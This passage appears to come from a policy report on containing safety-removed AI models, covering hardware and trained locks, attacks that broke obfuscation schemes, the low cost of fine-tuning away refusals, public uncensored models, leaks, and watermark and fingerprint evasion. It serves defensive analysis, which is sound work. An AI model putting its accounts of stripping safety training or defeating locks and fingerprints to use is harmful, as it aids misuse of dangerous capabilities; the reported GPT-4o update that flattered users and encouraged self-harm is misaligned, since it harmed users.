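This is good evidence that the scrambled weights give an attacker no head start. An attacker with that much data could still throw away the locked file and train a new network, which might work quite well for a small classifier. Very few thieves could afford the data and computing power to do this for a large language model, so this kind of lock should be more valuable there than on the models in the experiment.

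Deep-Lock could be too slow, though, because it decrypts the weights again for every request so that the unlocked model never stays in memory. This noticeably slowed the largest of the three models, and a language model with 70 billion weights would require far more decryption. As with the Raspberry Pi prototype, someone with full control of an approved machine could also try to capture the true weights while the processor uses them.

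### Taking the key from the chip

A stored key can leak, and whoever has it can unlock the model anywhere. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the key by using tiny irregularities left by a chip's manufacture. The software sends the chip a string of bits, called a challenge, and the irregularities determine the response. Another chip of the same design gives a different response to the same challenge.

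Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property in Neural Network Models*, used these responses to encrypt some of a model's weights:

encrypted weight = w XOR f(c)

The model's files include the challenge c but not the response f(c), which only the right chip can supply. Applying XOR with the same response recovers w.

The researchers tried this on four small models that recognised handwritten digits, clothing, spoken commands and the tone of film reviews. Encrypting about 20% of the weights in one layer was enough to spoil them. The film-review model did no better than a coin toss when they encrypted 10% to 20% of the layer.

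The experiment used a PUF simulated in software, so it is weak evidence of how reliably a real chip would unlock a model. If the part that supplies the PUF's responses breaks, the owner has to encrypt the original model again for the replacement part.

Leaving most of the weights readable makes the lock faster but may also make it easier for someone to restore the damaged weights by further training, a question Dorfmeister and colleagues left for future research. The method would also need changes for a large model, because it stores 12 bytes of extra data for each encrypted weight. Encrypting a fifth of a 70-billion-weight model would require 168 GB of extra data, more than the 140 GB model itself. A developer could avoid this by using one response as the key for the whole file.

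*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and design but no approved hardware. Its "hard lock" encrypts the weights with a fingerprint of the approved chip. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with more than 10 million weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10% with a wrong one, no better than guessing. Unlocking took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time and was needed only when the model loaded.

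The lock fails if an attacker can guess the chip's fingerprint. One version of the fingerprint counts how many clock cycles a chip needs for a long series of additions. The result has at most 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possible values. At 0.3 seconds per guess, trying them all on the small test model takes under four days of processor time.

Clifford and colleagues slowed this down by making wrongly decrypted weights look normal, so the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. With their better encryption method, trying every value takes about 16 days of processor time, or less than four hours if the attacker divides the work among 100 processors. Larger models would take longer to check.

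A thief may not need to guess, because chips of the same model can share a clock fingerprint, as can some chips of different models, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000. Anyone who buys or rents a matching chip can unlock the file. The method could still help a developer keep an AI model off most hardware, but it can't tie a helpful-only model to one server.

Another fingerprint uses the small rounding errors a chip makes in long calculations. These errors also depend on the software version, so an ordinary update could lock out an honest customer. The strongest fingerprint comes from the state of a chip's memory when the chip starts up. It has more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, and can identify a single chip. But in a poster from April 2025, Clifford and colleagues noted that it needs firmware support that is missing.

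### Training a model to need a signal

A developer can also leave the weights unencrypted and train the model to work only when it receives a specific signal. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with image classifiers. The approved device adds a small pattern of pixels to every image, and the response of the device's PUF determines the pattern. A thief without the device doesn't know the pattern.

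During training, the model sees some images with the pattern and their true labels, and others without the pattern and with random wrong labels. Training reduces this total:

loss = average of [error(image with signal, true label) + λ × error(image without signal, random wrong label)]

The number λ sets the weight of the images without the signal. Because the wrong labels are random, the model can't learn one fixed wrong answer.

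The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary, unlocked version scored 94.23%.

| Version | With the true signal | With no signal | With the attacker's substitute signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 94.13% | 6.02% | 94.26% |
| Locked and hardened | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |

Guessing would score 10%, so 6.02% is oddly low. The wrong labels were never the true one, and the model apparently learned to avoid the right answer. To do that, it must still have some information about the right answer in its weights, which the lock hides but does not remove.

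Yang and colleagues then tested an attacker who has the weights and some correctly labelled images, and knows about the lock but not the signal. General backdoor-detection tools restored accuracy to only 31% to 35%, because they search for a pattern that causes one particular wrong answer. An attack designed for this lock found a substitute signal that worked slightly better than the real one. The attack also succeeded on most of the other models and image sets.

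To resist this attack, the researchers trained the model on images with heavy random noise. The substitute signal then stopped working, but the authorised user lost nearly 16 percentage points of accuracy. Few customers would accept the even larger loss on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where authorised accuracy fell to 18.52%, compared with 56.27% for an unlocked model.

The hardening's mathematical guarantee covers only small changes to the image, but an attacker with the file can also change the weights. The one test of further training used 100 images, a tiny fraction of CIFAR-10, and barely changed the locked accuracy. Alam and colleagues gave their attacker a much larger share, a tenth of the training data, so this test is weak evidence that the lock would survive a serious attempt to retrain the model.

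Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, moved the signal inside the network. They picked a few units in each layer at random and trained the model to be accurate only when the software sets those units to secret values, which they call "passwords". They report an accuracy loss of about 1% and claim that the lock resists fine-tuning and the removal of units. But they also assume the attacker can read the device's memory at any time. Such an attacker could presumably read the secret values while the software handles an authorised request.

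### Making a stolen model slower

A thief may also be deterred if a stolen model is expensive to run. What Clifford and colleagues call a soft lock takes advantage of differences between AI chips. Some chips can save time by skipping weights that are zero, while others are faster with particular number formats. The developer trains the model to work in a form that suits the approved chips and to fail in a form that suits others:

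loss = error(approved form) + λ × (ε − error(other form))²

Here ε is a high level of error that the developer chooses. Training keeps the error low in the approved form and pushes it towards ε in the other.

One locked ResNet-18 scored 93% on CIFAR-10 with all its weights but only 10% with a quarter of them set to zero, a common way to reduce the computation a model needs. Locks based on number formats were less reliable. With a lock between two 8-bit formats, accuracy fell to 47% even in the authorised format and was only six points lower in the other.

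A thief can get around a soft lock by imitating the approved chip in software. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this slows OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Its speed fell from 4,692 tokens per second to 2,468 with one type of lock and from 3,505 to 1,865 with the other, so the thief would pay roughly twice as much for each answer. That might matter to a company selling a pirated service on thin margins, but probably not to a government that had stolen one of the world's best models.

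Further training can remove the lock instead. In one set of tests, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy. Other locked models never fully recovered, even though the attacker had training data that a real thief might lack. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights recovered much of the lost accuracy with very little effort. The researchers accept that none of their locks provides security on its own.

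### Passwords for language models

With a language model, the signal could be a password in the prompt or a phrase that identifies the user. The developer would train the model to answer well when the prompt contains the signal and badly when it doesn't. The developer could also lock only some abilities, for example by training the model to refuse to write attack software unless the signal is present. One file could then serve as both the ordinary and the safety-removed version.

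This would be a risky way to distribute a safety-removed model. Everyone with the ordinary version would also have the hidden one, and a single leaked phrase would unlock every copy. A phrase is easy to leak because users can share it and it may appear in logs. The developer could have trusted hardware add the phrase to each prompt so that users never see it, but then the lock would depend on that hardware.

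Someone with the weights might not need the phrase. If the lock consists of trained refusals, further training can remove them, as it can in any other model. If the model gives bad answers instead of refusing, an attacker would need good ones to train on. An authorised user can easily collect these by asking questions with the phrase, and can then fine-tune the model to give the same answers without it. A thief without the phrase would have to write the answers or get them from another model.

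Results from image classifiers also suggest that guessing is a risk. Yang and colleagues' attacker never found the real signal but found a different one that worked as well. A substitute signal could be harder to find with text, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but has to swap whole words. A developer would still have to test this on a language model before relying on it.

### Hiding part of a language model

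Developers who want to limit what a device's owner can do with a model can keep part of it in protected hardware. A protected processor in a phone or an ordinary server is usually too slow to run a whole language model, so researchers have split the work. The protected processor stores the secret data, and an unprotected AI chip does the large multiplications.

The simplest version hides some of the model's layers and exposes the rest. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack in which someone combines the exposed weights with a similar public model, then trains the result on the protected model's answers.

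Newer schemes disguise the weights before sending them to the AI chip. The chip multiplies an input X by a disguised matrix W′, and the protected processor corrects the result to get X × W. The correction has to take little computation, or the protected processor might as well do the whole multiplication. Shuffling the columns of W and multiplying each column by a secret number both meet this requirement.

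Each column has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Multiplying it by a positive number changes its length, and shuffling changes its place in the list, but neither changes its direction. If the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, most columns point in nearly the same direction as their public counterparts, so someone can match the two sets and undo the shuffling. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang and colleagues used this weakness in 2025 to break five schemes.

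Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too:

disguised column = p × w + q × v

Here w is the original column, p and q are secret numbers that differ between columns, and v is a secret arrow that all columns share. ArrowCloak then shuffles the results.

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues also broke ArrowCloak. Every column contains some of the same vector v, so an attacker can compare many columns to estimate v's direction and then remove it. The attack requires the disguised weights and the public base model, but no training data or queries to the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers, including one based on the language model GPT-2, gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs.

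ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers use because they believe it is very difficult. Proving this required showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem.

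Using more secret arrows makes the attack less effective. With 512 of them in BERT-base, a small language model, the rebuilt model's answers matched the original's only 48.05% of the time, about as often as guessing would on that two-answer task. But each column in BERT-base's square matrices has only 768 numbers. Correcting the AI chip's result would take the protected processor 2 × 512 / 768, or about 1.33, times as many multiplications as computing the layer itself, so using the chip would increase the processor's work.

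Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a more general weakness a month later. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, are all special cases of one formula:

W′ = (W + S + L) × D × P

S changes a small number of weights, L adds a mask built from a few secret vectors, D multiplies each column by a number, and P shuffles the columns. Even all four together leave most of the information about the columns' directions exposed.

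In the tests, the attacker owns the device, knows the public base model and can ask the protected model questions. The attack needs at least four differently disguised copies of the same weights. Some schemes produce these copies because they change the disguise regularly to make it harder to break. The attacker also needs a set of labelled examples at most 1% the size of the original training set, which is at most 600 examples for a training set of 60,000.

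The researchers tested four models, the largest of which, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.5 billion weights. They report that the attack can produce close substitutes for models protected by the earlier schemes. Against their own improved disguise, the attacker did no better on average than someone who sees only the model's answers. However, they didn't adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. Since ArrowCloak failed, a developer would have good reason to wait for other researchers to attack the new disguise before relying on it.

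Both attacks are most useful against fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, because they need the public base model for comparison. A helpful-only version of a closed model has no public base, but a thief who had stolen the ordinary version might be able to use it for the comparison, and a customer might already have a copy of the ordinary version.

### Why locks work better against thieves than customers

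Most of these experiments used small image classifiers, and a 70-billion-weight language model is thousands of times larger than ResNet-18. Encryption should still work at that size, because it treats the weights as a list of numbers, whatever they do. Trained locks are less certain to work. A wrong answer is easy to define for an image with one of ten labels, but a language model performs many kinds of tasks, and the developer would have to spoil all of them without hurting the authorised version. Yang and colleagues' basic lock already reduced ResNet-18's authorised accuracy by more than six points when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100.

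Whether a lock survives further training depends largely on how much useful information remains in the file. A model with a trained lock still contains most of what the original training produced, so a thief only has to make it usable, whereas a thief who has a fully encrypted model without the key must start from nothing. No test here shows how much data it would take to make a locked large language model usable, but it would probably take far less than training a new one.

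An authorised customer has a much easier task than a thief, because the model already works on the customer's machine. The customer may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory, save the signal or collect thousands of good answers for fine-tuning. The researchers largely left out such customers. Clifford and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no approved hardware, and Dorfmeister and colleagues considered only an attacker who has the file but can't query the chip. The partly shielded schemes were designed to stop the device's owner, but researchers broke several of them within about a year.

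A developer that wants to restrain a customer therefore needs to hold the whole model in protected memory and use remote attestation to check the customer's machine before releasing the key. A lock adds little protection against the customer in that arrangement, but it could help if the key leaked. If the developer had also encrypted the weights with a fingerprint unique to the customer's chip, a thief with the file and the key would still need access to that chip.

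## If every copy is contained, can others make the same thing?

Even if a developer keeps every copy of a safety-removed model on machines it trusts, anyone who knows how to remove refusals can still remove them from another model, much as Apple's engineers could have rebuilt their unlocking software. On this argument, containing one file achieves little because the method is already public.

A method for removing a model's safety training is useless without weights to apply it to. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that outsiders can't modify a closed model's weights because they can't access them. Hosted fine-tuning is a partial exception. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Zhan and colleagues used a developer's fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's refusals, but the altered version stayed on the developer's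 servers. Without such a service, someone who wants a safety-removed Claude would first have to steal Claude's weights.

The dispute therefore comes down to whether an open-weight model can do the same job about as well. If one can, an outsider can download it and repeat the method. Otherwise, the outsider has to steal a closed model's weights or train a comparable model from scratch, so containment still protects something that is hard to get elsewhere.

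### What removing the refusals costs

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Three H100 processors, enough to run a model of that size, would cost about $75,000 to buy. *MAIAM* also cites a team that removed a model's safety training with only about a hundred examples, and another that found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

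These results left open how much dangerous knowledge the refusals had been hiding. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this on five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They made altered versions of each, some by fine-tuning and some by editing the weights directly. One of their fine-tuning sets had just 51 examples. They then measured how often each version answered 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and how well it did on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. Multiplying the two gives a score:

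effective dangerous capability = accuracy × share of dangerous requests answered

The "safety gap" is the altered version's score minus the original's. For example, a model that gets 80% of the test right but answers only 4% of dangerous requests scores 0.03. An altered version that also gets 80% right but answers 90% of the requests scores 0.72, so the gap is 0.69.

Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, though the 70-billion-weight model answered many more than the others. Altered versions answered up to 95%. Altering the models barely changed their accuracy on the knowledge test. Larger models scored higher on that test, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, so the safety gap also grew with size.

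Fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, though larger models lost less. Directly edited versions scored about as well as the originals. The researchers couldn't directly edit the 405-billion-weight model, so their evidence for this cheaper and less damaging method only covers models of up to 70 billion weights.

The score is only a rough guide to danger. Each test question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing but answered every request would still score about 0.25. The test questions are also harmless, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. On the other hand, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) notes that its small training sets may not bring out everything a model can do.

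A newer test suggests that much stronger models are no better protected. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this weakened the model's refusals but left it able to do most of its normal tasks. Many users wouldn't need an altered version. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the original's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the result agrees with FAR.AI's.

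### How many altered models are public?

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original safety-removed models on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Taking down an original therefore does little to reduce the supply.

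Making these models has also become easier. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. An automated tool then let people who knew little about a model's internals make them, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of publishers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The survey also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend safety-removed models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Most of the others could have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the largest group is general chatbots.

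All of these figures are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the entries and didn't check its accuracy against human judgments. The survey counts library entries, several of which may contain the same weights, and it misses copies that are private or hosted on other websites.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. That figure exaggerates demand for safety-removed models because it includes 20 million downloads of Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that people download for many other reasons. A single user can also download the same model repeatedly.

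More than a thousand publishers have repeated the method, but the counts are a weaker guide to how capable the resulting models are. Models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop, make up 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' survey. A helpful-only version of Mythos would be far more capable than these small models, so the value of containing it depends on how good the best open-weight models are.

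### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller set of simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

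In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, but on overall ability it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI lists its earlier and later estimates in *Open-weight models*, including Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Published | Ability | Lag |
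|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend, partly because they use different tests and models, but they all put the lag at a matter of months. That is surprisingly short, since developers of open models often have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took less than a tenth as much computation as training GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against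 150 for GPT-5. Distillation of closed models may be one reason followers can catch up with so little computation.

Open models can lag further behind closed ones in one skill than they do on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat them. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent closed models. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome, as TechInformed reports, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

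GLM-5.3 arrived a month later and did much better. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the same part of Chrome, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. That suggests a lag of only about four months on this skill. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on a broader range of hacking tests, which are better evidence of overall ability but may not matter to someone who only wants to attack browsers. Researchers at Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, so the evidence of its ability doesn't come only from Anthropic.

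### How long is containment useful?

If a comparable open model arrives L months after a closed model's release, a stolen safety-removed version of the closed model gives the thief an advantage for about:

months of advantage = L − months since the closed model's release

Suppose the 90-day loan of a helpful-only model to a testing firm starts on the day the ordinary version goes on sale. With a lag of four to seven months, a copy stolen on the last day of the loan would still put the thief one to four months ahead of anyone using open models, so protection would still be needed after the loan ends.

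The formula also covers models that aren't yet on sale. A helpful-only snapshot from two months before release would need protection for six to nine months. A developer that alters an eight-month-old model probably gains little by binding it, unless the model has a skill in which open models are unusually weak.

The delay also depends on the user's hardware. The best open models need expensive servers, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. A government could use an open replacement as soon as it came out, while someone with a gaming computer might have to wait several months longer. Those who can rent a server may save money by switching. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

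A lag of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable open models were available, according to Fasano and colleagues. AISI calls such a lag "preparation time". However, the vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, and many organisations take months to install updates. Biological weapons pose a harder problem, because developing a defence such as a new vaccine may take much longer than the lag.

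### Can developers make removal harder?

If developers of open models could make refusals difficult to remove, repeating the method would cost more and containing an altered version would protect it for longer. One approach is to train the model to resist later fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly imitates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harmful tasks, then adjusts the original weights so that this works less well. In simplified form, training tries to reduce:

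loss = error on ordinary tasks + λ × harmful ability after simulated fine-tuning

The number λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will sacrifice for resistance. Researchers who propose such defences often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even the best defences last only several hundred steps (small updates to the weights) when other researchers attack them.

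Perhaps the most damaging result came in 2024, when Qi and colleagues re-examined two prominent defences, TAR and RepNoise. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, small changes to the attacker's training settings were enough to defeat defences of this kind. A developer can imitate only some attacks, and a real attacker can choose another. Defences that survive longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues thought developers could at best hope to make removing safeguards sufficiently laborious, since enough fine-tuning can undo them in any model.

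In the other approach, the developer filters documents on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, out of the training data before the main training begins. The model can then provide little information on that subject even if someone removes its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this with less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although their filter also discarded many harmless documents. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than models with the other kind of defence.

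O'Brien and colleagues also found a serious weakness in their method. The filtered model could still answer well when they gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper along with the question. An attacker could supply such documents by connecting the model to a search engine. Nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that lacks the background knowledge would be worse at finding the right documents, as a human novice would be.

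Filtering has also had mixed results elsewhere. Another team found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and it does little to control general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to answer harmful requests. It may be especially difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle might be getting suitable training data. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes filtering as more robust than other protections, but protections for open models as immature overall.

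Governments could instead make capable base models harder to obtain. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says a government could ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban against Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He is replying to the common objection that safety rules for open models are pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards. Such a ban would probably deter many ordinary users, who need somewhere to download or run a large model. It wouldn't affect people who already had the file and their own servers, and MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach companies abroad. The best open models tested in 2026 were Chinese, so a ban would need China's cooperation to have much effect on the supply.

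### Two worked cases

In the first case, a developer lends a testing firm a safety-removed version of its newest closed model, at a time when no open model is nearly as capable. In the second, a company gives the same firm a safety-removed version of an open model with similar ability. The costs in the table are hypothetical, but the large difference in the cost of repeating the method reflects the evidence above.

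| Route | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the altered file, without binding | $2 million | $2 million |
| Copy the altered file, with binding | $50 million | $50 million |
| Borrow an approved account | $10 million | $10 million |
| Repeat the method | $20 million | $1,000 |
| Cheapest route without binding | $2 million | $1,000 |
| Cheapest route with binding | $10 million | $1,000 |

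For the closed model, nearly all of the $20 million is the cost of stealing the ordinary weights, since removing the refusals afterwards is cheap. Binding raises the cost of reuse fivefold, from $2 million to $10 million, but not to $50 million, because a thief would borrow an account instead. If the ordinary weights were poorly guarded and cost only $3 million to steal, binding the altered version would raise the cost of reuse only to $3 million. The developer therefore has to protect both sets of weights, even though the ordinary version would refuse the thief's requests at first.

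Binding doesn't make the open model more expensive to reuse. An outsider can download the base model for free and remove its refusals for $1,000, so they have no reason to break into the testing firm. The firm might still want to secure its copy to avoid blame if someone misused it, but that wouldn't stop others from getting the same capability.

Binding can still protect an altered open model that has learned something new. Suppose the company also fine-tuned the model on its private records of unpublished software flaws, and gathering similar records would cost an outsider $3 million. Binding would then raise the cost of reuse from $2 million to about $3 million, the cost of repeating the method. The company would have to guard the training records as carefully as the model, because a thief could use them to fine-tune the public base model.

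Binding may also help before a developer publishes a model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer could first release a version locked to particular hardware and watch for problems, though they expect this to be useful only in niche applications because it needs specialised equipment. Once the developer publishes the ordinary weights, anyone can alter them, so the earlier lock no longer offers protection.

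The protection from keeping a model closed is also temporary. If a rival publishes an open model of similar ability five months later, the cost of repeating the method falls from $20 million to about $1,000, however well the developer has guarded its own file.

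## Can a copy that has escaped be traced, recalled or proven deleted?

Developers have lost control of model files several times, usually because of their own mistake, a customer or a researcher. They often asked websites to remove the copies, and the websites generally agreed, but other people had already saved the files.

### What happened when files got out

Meta announced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to them on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that it spread quickly. A torrent lets people download a file from one another instead of from a central website. According to Futurism's *Loose Lips*, someone with early access most likely leaked the model, but the article named nobody.

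Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request a few days later. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a notice to GitHub, which applied it to 403 repositories, or project folders. The main repository contained only a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made LLaMA a little harder to find but did not affect the torrent.

In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, it beat the strongest open model of the time in most tests, and people soon guessed that it came from the French developer Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers, so a fine-tuned model had escaped its intended use. Mensch didn't demand its removal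 but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark led him to the customer. With so few early customers, he could also have found out by asking them.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the model WizardLM 2, then tried to recall it by deleting it within hours, because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again.

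The best-documented recent leak involved code instead of weights. On 31 March 2026 people discovered that Anthropic had accidentally included a debugging file in an update of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The file pointed to an archive of about 500,000 lines of source code on the company's cloud storage, according to *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) describes this code as a harness, which connects a model to an application. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error. It had exposed an early version of the same program in February 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In March 2025 GitHub applied a takedown notice from Anthropic, presumably about that early version, to 438 repositories (Anthropic, 2025).

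The 2026 leak spread within hours. One post linking to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks, which are linked copies of a repository, before Anthropic took the code down. GitHub then blocked about 8,100 repositories, but many contained no leaked code. The repository named in Anthropic's complaint was in the same fork network as the company's own public repository, so GitHub also blocked forks that contained only code Anthropic had meant to share.

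Anthropic reduced its DMCA takedown request to one repository and 96 forks. *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, a French account of the episode, reports that other copies were still easy to find on GitHub and had also appeared on Codeberg, a German site. The source of the leak was known, since Anthropic had published the file itself, but that did not help to get the code back.

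Outsiders have also used a restricted model without taking its file. Spider's Web's *Ich technologia miała być ściśle tajna. Internet już znalazł dziurę* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that a small group got access to Claude Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group used the access of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor and guessed where the model was online. They kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid being noticed. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had reached its main systems.

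If no weights left Anthropic, the company could stop the group by cutting off its access. Casper and colleagues describe the same difference between two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

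### Tracing a copy to its recipient

A developer that gives the same model to several customers can put a different mark in each copy. One way is to choose a secret list, r, of plus and minus ones for each customer and change the weights by a tiny amount, ε, in the direction of the list:

marked weight = w + ε × r

If a copy turns up, the developer subtracts the original weights, multiplies each difference by the matching entry in a customer's list and adds up the results. The total is large for the customer who received that copy and close to zero for the others. Changes that somebody made afterwards mostly cancel out, because they have nothing to do with the secret list. If those changes have a typical size σ and the mark covers n weights, then

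strength of the match = (ε / σ) × √n

Suppose later fine-tuning changed the weights by 100 times as much as the mark did. With a million marked weights, the strength is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. An innocent customer's list would reach a strength of 6 by chance about once in a billion tries, so even with 1,000 customers, the risk of a false match at that level is about one in a million. This calculation assumes the later changes are unrelated to the mark.

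The developer needs the file to do this, but whoever has the copy might offer it only through a website. The developer can prepare for that by training each copy to give particular strange answers to a set of secret questions. These answers are a fingerprint, a feature that identifies a model from its weights or outputs.

Models also have natural fingerprints, because fine-tuning barely changes the directions of the columns in a model's weights. A developer can use this fingerprint to recognise models derived from its own. But it can't show which customer leaked the file, because every customer's copy has the same fingerprint.

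Experiments suggest that marks often survive routine changes to a model. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues could still read their mark in an image classifier after either fine-tuning it or removing 65% of its weights to compress it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues trained 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into a language model with 8 billion weights, and could still identify the model after standard fine-tuning.

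Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024) found in *Have You Merged My Model?* that combining the weights of several models, known as merging, removed the watermarks they tested but not the secret answers.

Someone who expects a fingerprint is much harder to catch. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues considered a dishonest host that controls what users see. They bypassed all ten recent schemes they attacked while keeping the model useful. So a surviving fingerprint is good evidence against the recipient it identifies, but the absence of one doesn't show that a model is unrelated to the original.

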